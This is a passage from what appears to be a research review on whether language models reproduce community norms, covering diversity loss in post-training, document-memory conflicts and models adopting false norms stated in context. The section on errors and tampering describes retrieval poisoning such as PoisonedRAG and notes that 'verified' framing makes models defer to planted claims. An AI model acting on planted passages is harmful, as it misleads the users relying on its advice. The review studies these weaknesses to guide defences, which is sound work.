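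Instruction tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy on the World Values Survey task only slightly, from 42.1% to 40.4%. The model's average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's real answer, rose much more, from 1.50 to 4.10. That corresponds to a typical probability of 22% before tuning and less than 2% after. When the tuned model was wrong, it gave the real answer very little probability. This matters for fidelity because if 20% of hosts in a community open gifts immediately, a model of that community should be able to represent that 20%. In a separate test of how well models match the spread of people's answers, the instruction-tuned versions did worse than the pretrained ones on all seven datasets.

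Spectrum tuning, the researchers' alternative, starts from a pretrained model. Each training sequence contains a description of a task followed by many examples in random order, and the model learns only from predicting the outputs. Since many different outputs can follow the same description, a model that puts all its probability on one answer will often predict badly. The model predicts better if it adjusts to the examples as more of them appear.

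On tasks from sources outside the training data, the resulting models were usually as steerable as the pretrained ones and sometimes more so. They matched the spread of people's answers better than the pretrained models in 10 of 21 comparisons and worse in only one. They also put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about half for the pretrained models. They were generally worse than instruction-tuned models on standard tests of ability.

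When Sorensen and colleagues applied their method to instruction-tuned models, the average mismatch with people's answers fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same level they reached when starting from pretrained weights. As with recognition training, a modest amount of further training undid much of the harm from instruction tuning. This matters especially for a community that can't get a pretrained model.

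The stage of post-training that reduces variety most seems to depend on the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared three lines of models built from the same Olmo 3 base. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One line began with demonstrations of reasoning from only two teacher models and lost 62% of the base model's variety at that stage. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, its loss by the end of post-training was 78%. A second line continued from that narrowed model with demonstrations from a wider range of sources and recovered some of the variety before losing it again in preference training. The third line skipped both demonstrations and preference training, went straight to reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, and kept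 93% of the base model's variety.

The third line fits the formula because if a reward doesn't distinguish between two customs, the reward gap is zero and their odds stay the same. Similarly, *Value Drifts* (2025) found that demonstrations largely set the values a model expresses and that standard preference training then changes them little, perhaps because the answers in ordinary preference data seldom differ much in their values. Some of the variety lost in the other lines consisted of wrong answers, and losing those is not a problem.

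### Choosing a base model

A community that can choose its model could take a pretrained one and avoid the developer's post-training. Sorensen and colleagues suggest something like this for cases where steering to a particular user matters, but note that companies often don't offer the pretrained versions of their proprietary models. Pretrained models are also poor at following instructions, as Sorensen (2025) points out in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*. In *Spectrum Tuning*, fewer than 20% of their outputs were valid when they were given only a description of what to write, compared with more than 70% for instruction-tuned models. The host in Jakarta might therefore get no usable advice from a pretrained model.

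So some post-training is necessary, and the choice of method matters. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on controlled mixtures of two groups' opinions, using five different sequences of methods. On the questions the training covered, every sequence made the models favor the majority opinion more strongly than the mixture did. A community that trained a model on its divided opinions could therefore end up with a model more one-sided than its members. Letting the models reason before answering kept their answers much closer to the mixture.

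Liu and colleagues also tried to remove an existing lean from models. Further training on a roughly even mixture of demonstrations brought every version of Llama-3.1-8B back to neutral. DPO on an even mixture left the lean nearly unchanged, and with some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture restored neutrality. Demonstrations therefore look like the better tool for a community that inherits a model with the wrong default.

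The community should also ask whether the model was trained on another model's outputs. When Liu and colleagues trained small models on a larger model's outputs, the small models picked up its preferences, even though none of the outputs were answers to explicit opinion questions. A small open model could inherit a default this way from a commercial model that the community had chosen not to use.

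Whoever does the post-training could also set the mixture of views directly. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a second penalty for departing from a chosen target mixture. In the gift example, with an even target and their standard setting for the penalty, the share of answers that advise opening the gift at once would level off at about 52.5%, however high β went. In two preliminary runs, the models' mixture of views moved toward the target but didn't reach it. The researchers have not yet tested whether this method preserves steerability.

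Pretraining still matters. If a base model's pretraining data contained very little about Indonesian gift-giving, later training will have little to bring out. A community can check this by asking candidate models directly about its customs. However, it should not choose a model by its default answers alone. Two models may both tell the host to open the present, but an Indonesian column in the prompt may change the advice of only one. The community can test for this difference by putting its own passages in the prompt, even if it only rents its model.

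## When a document contradicts a model's memory, which does the model follow?

On questions of fact, current models usually follow the document if it is the only source in the prompt and nobody has told them to answer from memory. They follow it less often when their memory of the subject is strong, when they have already answered from memory, or when a second document supports the remembered answer. These findings come from five years of experiments on context-memory conflict, mostly with facts such as capital cities and film directors. Facts suit these experiments because researchers can check a model's memory and then write a passage that contradicts it.

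### Two early results that seemed to disagree

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) began with questions that a model could answer correctly from a passage. They then used software to replace the answer throughout the passage with another name of the same kind. In one example, the question was whom the United States fought in the First World War. In the altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan, but the model still answered Germany.

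Their main model, which they had trained on a set called Natural Questions, rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. It gave the memorized answer up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. The remaining answers matched neither, and many of them appeared nowhere in the passage. To compare models, the researchers used a memorization ratio:

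memorization ratio = memorized answers ÷ (memorized answers + document's answers)

For the Natural Questions model, the ratio was 27% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training and 1.5% on those whose answers had not. The ratio also rose with model size on familiar material, from under 15% in the smallest model to at least 50% in the largest. This looked like a problem for retrieval, since developers were building ever larger models.

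Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the altered passages had caused the earlier result. A passage in which London is the American capital and contains the Washington Monument is implausible. The researchers asked eight models questions without any documents and had each one explain its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. The researchers dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own explanation, so the remaining memories were fairly stable.

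When given name-swapped passages, the models often answered from memory, as in the earlier study. When given fluent passages, they mostly followed the passages instead. When two fluent passages contradicted the memory and no passage supported it, the memorization ratio was between 1.7% and 15.8% on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works. The ratio was higher for some models on questions that took several steps of reasoning, reaching 45% in one case.

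Some later accounts overstate the contrast. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, writes that models ignored the document about 47% of the time in the first study and followed it about 96% of the time in the second. The 96% matches ChatGPT's result with two passages, but the 47% appears to be a misreading. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, report that 47% of answers in the first study followed the document and 17% came from memory.

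### Coherence and repetition

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested how coherence affects 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In their basic prompt, they gave London as the capital of Poland in one sentence and then asked for Poland's capital. When they replaced such sentences with fluent passages of about 120 tokens, every model gave the document's answer more often, with a median rise of 19 percentage points. Length alone doesn't explain this, because adding unrelated text about plant cells made some models give the document's answer more often and others less often.

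Repeating a claim also makes models more likely to follow it. In one older family, models of every size followed a false claim 85% to 97% of the time when it was stated twice. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that when the answer was supposed to come from a passage, repeating the passage helped at least as much as adding an explanation of why it contradicts the model's belief. An archive in which a dozen columns mention the same custom may therefore be more useful than one with a single careful essay about it.

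The position of a passage in the search results also matters. Chen and colleagues studied a model that read 100 passages at once. When they changed the answer in all of them, the memorization ratio was only 3.6%, against 14.1% for a version that trained and ran on single passages. But the model relied on a few passages it treated as most relevant. When they left the top three alone and changed all the others, it still gave the original answer almost 70% of the time.

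When Xie and colleagues broke the evidence that ChatGPT had relied on into separate facts, ChatGPT switched to the opposing evidence, which was left whole, in 38% of cases. An engineer who cuts columns into short passages for an index may similarly separate a custom from the explanation that makes it convincing.

### How well the model knows the answer

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagreed because they mixed up three situations, which he calls regimes. In the first, the model sees one document and answers, and the quality of the document should matter most. In the second, the model's own answer is also an option, and the strength of its memory should matter most. In the third, the instructions determine which source the model should follow.

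He tested the first two on 450 PopQA questions, using the number of visits to a subject's Wikipedia page as a guide to how well models would know it. In the first test, a false sentence came just before the question. In the second, the model answered the question, and only then did the user present the false sentence as a new source. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer:

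| Model | Document alone | After the model's own answer, obscure subjects | After the model's own answer, well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% |

This largely fits the prediction about memory, except that Llama resisted documents about well-known subjects even in the first test. DeepSeek's figures are low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer about a quarter of the time. The evidence for the prediction about quality still comes from the older studies, because all of Jeripity Venkata's documents were single assertive sentences.

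The result implies that a model is less likely to follow the archive if it drafts an answer before searching. For the gift question, searching first would be safer.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that models tended to keep the memorized capital more often for countries that people write about more, but the pattern was clear in only 17 of the 31 models and absent in the two largest Qwen3 models. The researchers suggest that these two may have trained on so much text that they know even rare facts firmly. If so, a community can't count on a large model's memory being weak just because the subject is obscure.

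Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that every model could answer reliably without help. Some questions came from professional-level material in psychology, economics and health. When a document gave a wrong answer, the models adopted it in most cases, except on a test set whose passages openly contradict common knowledge. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often.

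Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's memory. Gemini and two open models sometimes identified the conflict in their reasoning but omitted it from the answer. The host in Jakarta might therefore never learn that the archive conflicts with the model's memory, whichever one the advice came from.

### What the task asks for

Instructions had the largest effect of anything Jeripity Venkata tried. He gave the five models 100 questions with a false document. When he told them to use only the document, they adopted the false answer essentially every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6% (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek). The operator of a community-only index can easily add the document-only instruction to every prompt.

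Results from Sun and colleagues suggest this won't always be enough. They took questions on which a model held a consistent belief, wrote passages that agreed with the belief or contradicted it, and built different tasks from the same material. Contradictions made little difference when the models only had to copy a sentence, but when they had to work out an answer from the passage and ignore their own beliefs, all six did worse if the passage contradicted those beliefs. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with its belief.

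Documents also interfered with recall. When GPT-5.2 was told to rely on memory alone, it was right 89% of the time if the accompanying passage agreed with its memory, but only 34% of the time if a plausible passage contradicted it.

The two studies' results probably differ because Jeripity Venkata's models only had to repeat a name from a single sentence. Giving advice is closer to the other study's harder task. The host in Jakarta wants to know what to do about this guest and this present, and a sentence copied from a column may not answer that.

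The wording of a question can matter as much as an explicit instruction. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorized capital when the prompt was formatted as a question and answer, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt was an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course". These were raw text prompts, so the difference may be smaller in a chatbot, but tests of a partition should still ask each question in several ways.

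Testers should also be careful about using a model to grade the answers. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o judged whether an answer about treating toothache at home matched the answer key. The answer matched, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because it also contained dangerous advice from the passage. A grader that defaults to American norms could likewise mark down good Indonesian advice.

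### Which conflicts does a partition remove?

An index that pools many communities' texts can also create conflicts between documents, because it can return an Indonesian column and an American one for the same question. Researchers call this inter-context conflict, and *ReCon* (2026) tests it separately from context-memory conflict.

A community-only index removes the American column and so removes the conflict between the two documents. It leaves the conflict between the Indonesian column and the model's memory. Whether that is much of an improvement depends on how differently models behave in the two situations, which Xie and colleagues measured on PopQA. The table gives memorization ratios, so a lower figure means that the model followed the contradicting passages more often:

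| Passages in the prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against the memory, none for it | 4% | 9% | 3% |
| 2 against, 1 for | 30% | 50% | 22% |
| 1 against, 1 for | 43% | 65% | 58% |
| 1 against, 2 for | 86% | 91% | 73% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because both contain two contradicting passages. Removing the one passage that agreed with the model's memory cut GPT-4's ratio from 50% to 9%. Seven of the eight models showed a large drop, and the other showed none. The models date from 2023, but the effect is large enough to be the best argument from this research for partitioning an index.

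In the toy model of the gift question, suppose that w, the weight of the community's texts, equals the share of GPT-4's answers that followed the contradicting passages. Then w would be about 0.5 with the American column in the prompt and 0.91 without it. Removing the column would lower the Indonesian answer rate from 50% to 25%, close to the true rate of 20%. This assumes that the model follows passages about customs as often as passages about film producers, which may well be wrong.

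Even a poor American passage can do harm if it agrees with the model's memory. When Xie and colleagues cut the passage supporting ChatGPT's memory down to a bare answer, ChatGPT chose that answer as often as before. When they cut down the contradicting passage instead, the share of answers that followed it fell from 57% to 19%. So in a pooled index, one offhand American remark might influence the model as much as a full article, while an Indonesian passage would need supporting detail.

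A partition can't remove disagreement within the community. In the toy example, one Indonesian host in five opens presents at once, and columns by such hosts belong in the archive. If a search returns one column from each side, the model again has a document that supports its American default. Chen and colleagues changed the answer in a random half of the relevant passages and found that their model still gave the original answer about twice as often as the new one (52% against 25%). They concluded that models use memory to choose between conflicting passages. In a divided community, a partition may therefore favor the local minority whose habits resemble the shared model's default.

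An Indonesian author may also describe the American habit in order to reject it, so a curator who keeps American texts out of the archive may still let in mentions of American customs. Sun and colleagues cite a study by Kortukov and others in which models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the context, even in passing. The older model that Chen and colleagues tested also had trouble with negation. When they changed a passage to say that a team "did not win" in a certain year, the model usually still gave that year as the answer.

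### From facts to norms

A document and a model's memory can describe different gift customs and both be right, whereas if they disagree on whether Poland's capital is Warsaw or London, at least one is wrong. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses a classification that separates opposing opinions on subjective topics from outdated information and misinformation. An Indonesian column on gift customs therefore doesn't have to refute the model's memory, only to make clear which custom applies.

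That could make norms easier to change than facts. A model may know both customs and favor one, much as it can know both an old fact and its replacement. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied cases in which models gave the outdated fact although they had also learned the newer one. Putting a date at the start of the prompt brought out the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. An Indonesian column might likewise cue something the model already knows.

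Other evidence suggests that models resist documents more. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes experiments with three kinds of facts: static ones, ones that change over time, and disputable ones that depend on a person's viewpoint. Documents changed models' answers about static facts more easily than answers about the other two kinds. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect, using how often people had edited a subject's Wikidata entry, and found none. But his questions were mostly about stable facts, and norms are more like disputable ones. The near-perfect rates for film directors therefore probably overstate how often models would follow documents about norms.

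Near-perfect rates wouldn't always be desirable for customs. A model that followed a single column 99% of the time would succeed in a study of facts, but its advice would almost never reflect the 20% of Indonesian hosts who open gifts at once.

Customs are also less likely to appear as plain statements. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) points out that earlier work on what makes a model agree with its context used explicitly stated beliefs. A columnist describing a birthday party might mention that the presents stayed in a pile by the door until the last guest had left, without ever stating the custom. The model must then infer it, and Sun and colleagues found that memory interferes in this kind of task.

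Augenstein reports that sharp contradictions are rare in documents that real searches return, and that experiments with artificial passages exaggerate how often models reject what they read. These findings ease the concern that models will reject documents outright. But Augenstein's group also found that models make more use of direct, assertive text, so they may make less use of a story about a party, which is neither direct nor assertive.

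The last difference between facts and norms is that a norm in a document may conflict with a preference the model learned in training, as well as with its memory. Developers have little reason to train a model to favor Warsaw over London except that it is correct, but people who rate answers may well reward one way of treating a guest. Even for facts, post-training changes how much models rely on memory. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it lowered the rate of memorized answers by about 13 points in Qwen3 and raised it by about 21 in the instruction-tuned version of Ministral. They did not test values, so we can only guess how a trained preference would affect whether a model follows the document.

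A model could have a preference that tests with capital cities would miss. It might correctly report what the column recommends and still advise against it, as in the "won't" failures that Dierking and colleagues describe. Luo and colleagues saw something similar when they asked models to write material based on false documents. GPT-5.4 usually did the task but corrected the false claim more often than the other models did, while Claude Sonnet 5 was the most likely to refuse when the stakes were high. Correcting and refusing are both sensible when a health leaflet contains an error, but a model that treated an unfamiliar custom as the same kind of error would correct the community's own archive.

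## Does a model follow a local norm that is stated in its context?

A model usually follows a local norm that its prompt states outright, especially if the prompt also names the place the norm comes from. When given both the norm and the place, three open models gave advice that matched the local custom more than 92% of the time. This is encouraging for a community-only index, but the models also followed most of the false norms in their prompts, even for countries whose real customs they had learned.

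Most of this evidence comes from CultureLens, a test set built by Arif and colleagues that includes the Indonesian gift scenario. It tests whether a model follows customs stated in its context, as the experiments with altered capital cities did for facts.

### One scenario, eight prompts

Each CultureLens scenario starts from a norm in the Cultural Atlas. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a short situation that doesn't name the country and two possible actions, one that fits the norm and one that goes against it. It also wrote a sentence stating the norm and another stating the opposite.

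The researchers could add a sentence to the gift scenario placing the birthday party in Indonesia, a sentence saying that people there don't open gifts right away, or a false sentence saying that they do. More than a third of the scenarios also came with a value, such as the importance of not offending others in the Thai scenario about a colleague's errors. The researchers combined these pieces into eight kinds of prompt, ranging from the situation alone to the situation with the country and a false norm.

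The three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B, chose between the two actions in one test and wrote their own advice in another. Two other models judged whether the written advice matched the documented norm. The judges never saw the false norm, so they couldn't reward a model for repeating it. Human annotators agreed with each judge on about 86% of labels, and where they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter.

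The table gives the share of written advice that matched the documented norm:

| What the prompt added to the situation | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| True norm | 76.0% | 77.4% | 82.4% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

The first row shows the default advice, given when the prompt named no country. This advice matched the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other 70 countries. The researchers read 45 of the mismatched answers for the other countries. Almost all recommended direct, punctual and egalitarian conduct of the kind found in office etiquette guides, and one described a fifteen-minute delay as unprofessional.

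To find out which country this default most resembled, the researchers measured how much naming each of the 75 countries changed the models' internal state just before they started to answer. This state is a long list of numbers in each layer that summarizes the prompt. Naming the United States changed it least in all three models. Advice tended to improve more for countries whose names changed the state more.

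Naming a country isn't a reliable remedy, though, even in much larger models. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured how far models' survey answers were from those of several countries. With no country in the prompt, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 were both closest to the United States. A prompt about Japan cut DeepSeek's distance from Japan from 252 to 98. The same kind of prompt increased GPT-5's distance from the United States from 87 to 318 but barely changed its distance from Japan, which went from 255 to 253. This is a good reason to tell a model what the custom is instead of only naming the country.

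### Do values work as well as norms?

An archive may contain more about a community's values than about its etiquette, so it matters whether a model can infer the etiquette from the values. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 2,633 short stories, also based on the Cultural Atlas. In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate to show how much he enjoyed dinner, and the model must say whether this was acceptable by answering yes, no or neutral. The prompt gave either the country (Egypt), the country and a value (appreciation for the host's effort), or a rule of thumb (leave a little food on the plate).

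The best models were right 51% to 56% of the time when given the country and 59% to 63% when given the country and value. When given the rule of thumb, Mistral-7B reached 82% and GPT-4 88%, although GPT-4 had an advantage because a version of it had written the stories. Two graduate students given the rule scored 96%. Models did worst on gift-giving, where customs can specify the number and color of the presents.

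These models date from 2023 and 2024, but greater size alone hasn't solved the problem. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 59% on the same stories when the country was not given and 54% when it was.

The scoring may make models look worse than they are. About a third of the stories were meant to be neutral because the accompanying rule had nothing to do with what happened. In one, Alex shares lunch with a friend who arrives unexpectedly, and the rule is about complimenting food. Answering "Yes, that was acceptable" seems sensible but counts as wrong. Even with the rule in the prompt, the stronger models averaged 42% on neutral stories.

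CultureLens avoids this problem by asking what someone should do, and it also found values less useful than norms. On the scenarios that had a value, advice matched the norm 76% to 89% of the time when the prompt gave the country and the value, and 63% to 77% of the time when it gave only the country. The value seems to help a model choose among things it already associates with a place. When asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks. When the prompt also included a value, the answer began with visiting family, which matches the documented norm. A collection of sermons might help in the same way, but only if the model already knew the relevant customs.

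### Norms that oppose the default

The averages in the table include many norms that the models would have followed anyway. A better test of a partition is whether a stated norm can change a model's advice, so Arif and colleagues separated the norms that matched the answer a model gave when no norm was stated from those that did not.

Outside the five English-speaking countries, models given a true norm that opposed their default followed it 61% to 67% of the time when the prompt didn't name the country and 88% to 92% of the time when it did. When the norm matched their default, they followed it at least 94% of the time either way.

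One scenario used the Samoan custom of pointing with the chin. When the prompt stated the norm but not the country, Gemma responded that the question was a trick and that people point with a finger. Gemma accepted the custom when the prompt mentioned Samoa. Qwen described a Saudi beckoning gesture as incorrect or even rude unless the prompt placed the scene in Saudi Arabia.

In the toy model of the gift question, w, the weight of the community's texts, would be about 0.9 with the country and 0.64 without it, based on these figures. The Indonesian answer rate would then be 26% and 42% respectively, against a true rate of 20%. This translation is rough because CultureLens treats one action as correct for each country and doesn't test whether a model can reproduce a split in local opinion.

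The effect of naming the country matters for how engineers build an index. A newspaper columnist writing for readers in Jakarta has little reason to say that the party took place in Indonesia. A retrieved passage might therefore reach the model as a general claim about gifts, the form that models are most likely to reject. The operator can easily fix this by adding the community's name to every passage.

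For some subjects, stating a norm in the context may not be enough. *CCBENCH* (2026), which uses health questions, found that telling a model which norms a person follows improved its answers, but models still rarely accommodated the norms that people actively followed.

### False norms

Giving the models a false norm along with the country made their advice worse than giving them no information. In the multiple-choice test, they picked the documented action 29% to 44% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

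The fairest comparison is between true and false norms that both contradict the answer a model would otherwise give. When the country was named, Llama adopted 85% of these true norms and 74% of the false ones, and Gemma adopted 85% and 77%. Qwen adopted 85% of the true norms but only 49% of the false ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent.

Naming the country alongside a false norm made two of the models less likely to give advice that matched the real custom. Llama's advice matched it 28% of the time when the prompt gave only the false norm and 18% when it also named the country. Gemma's rate fell from 26% to 17%, and Qwen's barely changed. Naming the country seems to make a model more likely to follow any stated norm, whether or not people there follow it.

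Over 80% of the answers that didn't match the real custom followed the false norm without reservation, so few would have alerted a user. Llama correctly answered that declining a second helping is polite in Sweden, but answered that it is impolite when the prompt contained the opposite norm. Its explanations sometimes included made-up cultural reasons that were not in the prompt. Qwen's explanations more often attributed the norm to the prompt, and some described the real custom before setting it aside.

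How the prompt presented the false norm mattered even more than which model read it. The researchers kept the wording of the norm the same and changed only what surrounded it. The table shows how often the advice still matched the real custom:

| Presentation of the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a guide to local customs as its source | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| With no source | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
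| Presented as hearsay | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| Moved ahead of the sentence naming the country | 38.8% | 43.5% | 80.5% |
| With a closing remark that the user is unsure of it | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Qwen's advantage disappeared when the norm came from a guide. This is worrying for retrieval, because passages from a document store usually appear as reference material.

### Are larger models more skeptical?

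Models of 8 to 27 billion weights are small by current standards, and Arif and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may resist false norms more often. Three other studies suggest that larger models still have the problem.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with a note saying that a verified source supported a wrong answer. In seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 but not Gemini-3.1-Pro, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. The researchers varied the wording in the five open models and found that "verified" notes changed the most answers and hedged suggestions the fewest. In most models, a user who claimed to be an expert was less persuasive than the verified source.

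*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 models on common-sense and arithmetic questions. Most gave more weight to a claim from a document than to the same claim from a user. Post-training may contribute to this preference, since pretrained Llama models leaned slightly toward users while the post-trained versions leaned toward documents. On average, models accepted a correct document about 90% of the time when their own answer was wrong, but kept a correct answer only 31% of the time when a document contradicted it.

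*ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested customs, which neither earlier study did. It attributed each of a set of real norms to a neighboring country and asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, whether the statement was accurate. Depending on the model, 41% to 71% of responses accepted the error or added a new one. Failure rates were only 2% to 17% when a statement presented a local norm as binding on everyone. This fits the CultureLens results, in which models often questioned an unfamiliar norm until the prompt attributed it to a country.

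The figures for neighboring countries may understate how well the models did, since neighbors share many customs and some of the statements labeled false could be true. But the models had an easier task than a model in a RAG system would have, because the prompt asked them to check the statement, while the host in Jakarta only wants to know what to do with the present.

### What happens to the knowledge a false norm overrides?

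When a model repeats a false norm about a country it seemed to have information about, it might have lost access to the right answer or still have it. Arif and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by interfering with the models as they generated text.

In their first method, the researchers left the false norm in the prompt but blocked the model's attention to its words while it generated the answer. Llama's share of correct advice rose from 18% to 58%, and Gemma's rose from 14% to 67%. The new rates were almost exactly the same as when the prompt named the country but contained no norm.

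Blocking the norm in four of Llama's 32 layers produced 73% of this effect. In Gemma, blocking it in six of 48 layers produced 86%. Blocking it in an equal number of later layers did almost nothing. The norm therefore affects the answer through a fairly narrow range of layers, about a third to halfway through the network.

Most of Qwen's layers don't use a form of attention that the researchers could block, so they used a second method, erasure, which overwrites the model's internal representation of the norm with an average taken from the rest of the scenario. Erasing the norm before layer 24 of 64 raised the share of correct advice from 47% to 77%. Erasing it after layer 36 raised the share by only about 8 points, because by then the norm had mostly spread to the rest of the network.

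The clearest result comes from scenarios that a model had answered correctly when given only the country. After reading a false norm, Llama gave the right advice in 26% of these scenarios and Gemma in 18%. Blocking the norm raised these rates to 89% and 86%, and erasure raised Qwen's from 53% to 93%. Blocking made much less difference in scenarios that Llama and Gemma had got wrong when given only the country. So the models still had the knowledge when they gave the wrong advice, but the stated norm overrode it.

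The models absorbed true norms as deeply as false ones, and when the researchers blocked a true norm, Llama and Gemma went back to what they would have said if given only the country. So an Indonesian passage may change the advice about this present, but it doesn't change the model's default, which will return if the next search finds nothing useful.

### Training a model to question norms

If the problem lies in how a model weighs a stated norm, teaching it more about each country may not help. Arif and colleagues tested this by training adapters on scenarios from 67 countries. They trained one adapter on prompts that gave only the country, with the right advice as the target. They trained a second on those prompts and on others with values, true norms and false norms, and its target answers corrected the false norms before giving advice.

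They then noticed that, as a side effect, the second adapter often applied a custom even when a person had a good reason to depart from it. If a host told visitors not to take off their shoes, for instance, a polite visitor would comply, but the adapter might still apply the custom. For Llama, the researchers trained a third version on requests of this kind as well.

| Llama's training | Right advice from the country alone | Right advice with a true norm | Right advice with a false norm | Follows a genuine request |
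|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 93% | 17% | 75% |
| Country-only prompts | 70% | 100% | 6% | 72% |
| Values, true norms and false norms added | 70% | 87% | 85% | 26% |
| Genuine requests added as well | 71% | 91% | 83% | 100% |

Training on countries alone made Llama more knowledgeable but also more likely to accept false norms. Adding false norms to the training data largely fixed this, but Llama then rejected some true norms and no longer followed most genuine requests. Gemma and Qwen showed the same pattern. The share of requests they followed fell from 84% to 36% for Gemma and 21% for Qwen.

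The improvement carried over to eight countries that the training had left out, including Indonesia, so the models had learned a general way of treating norms. Training also made true and false norms easier to tell apart from the models' internal states. Scores for this, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from between 0.67 and 0.85 to at least 0.94.

The third version looks like a good compromise, but the requests in its training and test data all had a similar form and were always genuine. When the prompt didn't name a country, this version also became easier to mislead, and its rate of correct advice under a false norm fell from 80% to 67%.

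A community should also be wary of this kind of training because the "false" norms were just the opposite of what a national guide said. Some communities do the opposite of what their country's guide describes, and so do some people in every community. In the toy example, a fifth of Indonesian hosts open presents at once, and a model trained this way might tell them they have misunderstood their own custom. Arif and colleagues themselves warn that such a model can dismiss a person who describes a real practice.

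Kumar and Chopra tried to reduce deference without further training by removing a pattern associated with endorsement by a source from the model's internal state. In one Qwen model, this cut agreement with wrong sources on trivia from 43% to 5%. They did not test whether the model still learned from correct sources, which is the purpose of an index.

### Errors and tampering in a community's index

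A community-only index depends on the model following the norms stated in its context, but the same tendency leads it to follow false ones. An explicit passage that names the community will usually override the model's default, so whoever controls the passages has considerable control over the advice. That could be an elder correcting a misconception, an editor copying a stereotype from a travel guide, or an outsider who gains access to the archive. Kumar and Chopra cite an earlier attack called PoisonedRAG, in which researchers planted documents in a retrieval database to make a model give answers they had chosen.

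Partitioning can give a false entry more influence over a model's answer. Xie and colleagues' experiments on facts showed that most models are much less likely to keep a remembered answer when no passage in the prompt supports it. Removing outside texts helps when the remembered answer is an American habit that doesn't apply, but if the remembered answer is the community's real custom and the archive is wrong, the partition may have removed the only document that would have exposed the error.

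Small communities are probably the most exposed to mistakes in the index. CultureLens treats each country as a single culture, and it found that models resisted false norms more often for countries they were more accurate about. For all three models, when a model answered correctly given only the country, its odds of resisting a false norm about the same scenario were more than three times as high. A model probably has much less information about a village or a diaspora community than about Sweden, so it would have less basis for resisting a mistake.

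The archive's own texts could then provide the missing check. If several people have independently described the same custom, a false passage may appear in the prompt alongside others that contradict it. An operator can also warn the model, as *NORMCRAFT* (2026) does with a notice above its retrieved norms. The notice says that the norms may be irrelevant or may describe a different country or group, and tells the model to use only those that apply. The results for hearsay and for the user's doubt suggest that such a notice could prevent many errors.

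A warning could also make the model return to its default norms when the stated norm is true. Arif and colleagues tried the different presentations only on false norms, so we can't tell from their results how many true ones a model would discard after the same warning. All their prompts were in English, and each norm was a single direct sentence, more explicit than much of what people write about their own customs. Before adding a warning, an operator would need to test it in the community's language, both on passages that members have confirmed and on passages with deliberate errors.

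## Can a model infer and apply norms from a community's own corpus?

On present evidence, models can only partly infer and apply norms from a community's own corpus. They usually follow a norm that the prompt states outright, but a community's archive rarely does this because its authors write for people who already know the customs. For the host in Jakarta to get the right advice, someone must have written about the custom, the retriever must find the passage, and the model must infer the custom from it and apply it in its answer.

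Failures at these stages compound. Suppose the archive covers 80% of the customs people ask about, the retriever finds the relevant passage 80% of the time, and the model infers the custom from it 80% of the time. Let the model then apply the custom 90% of the time, roughly the rate for norms that a prompt states along with the country. If every failure leaves the model with its default, the weight of the community's texts in the toy model is

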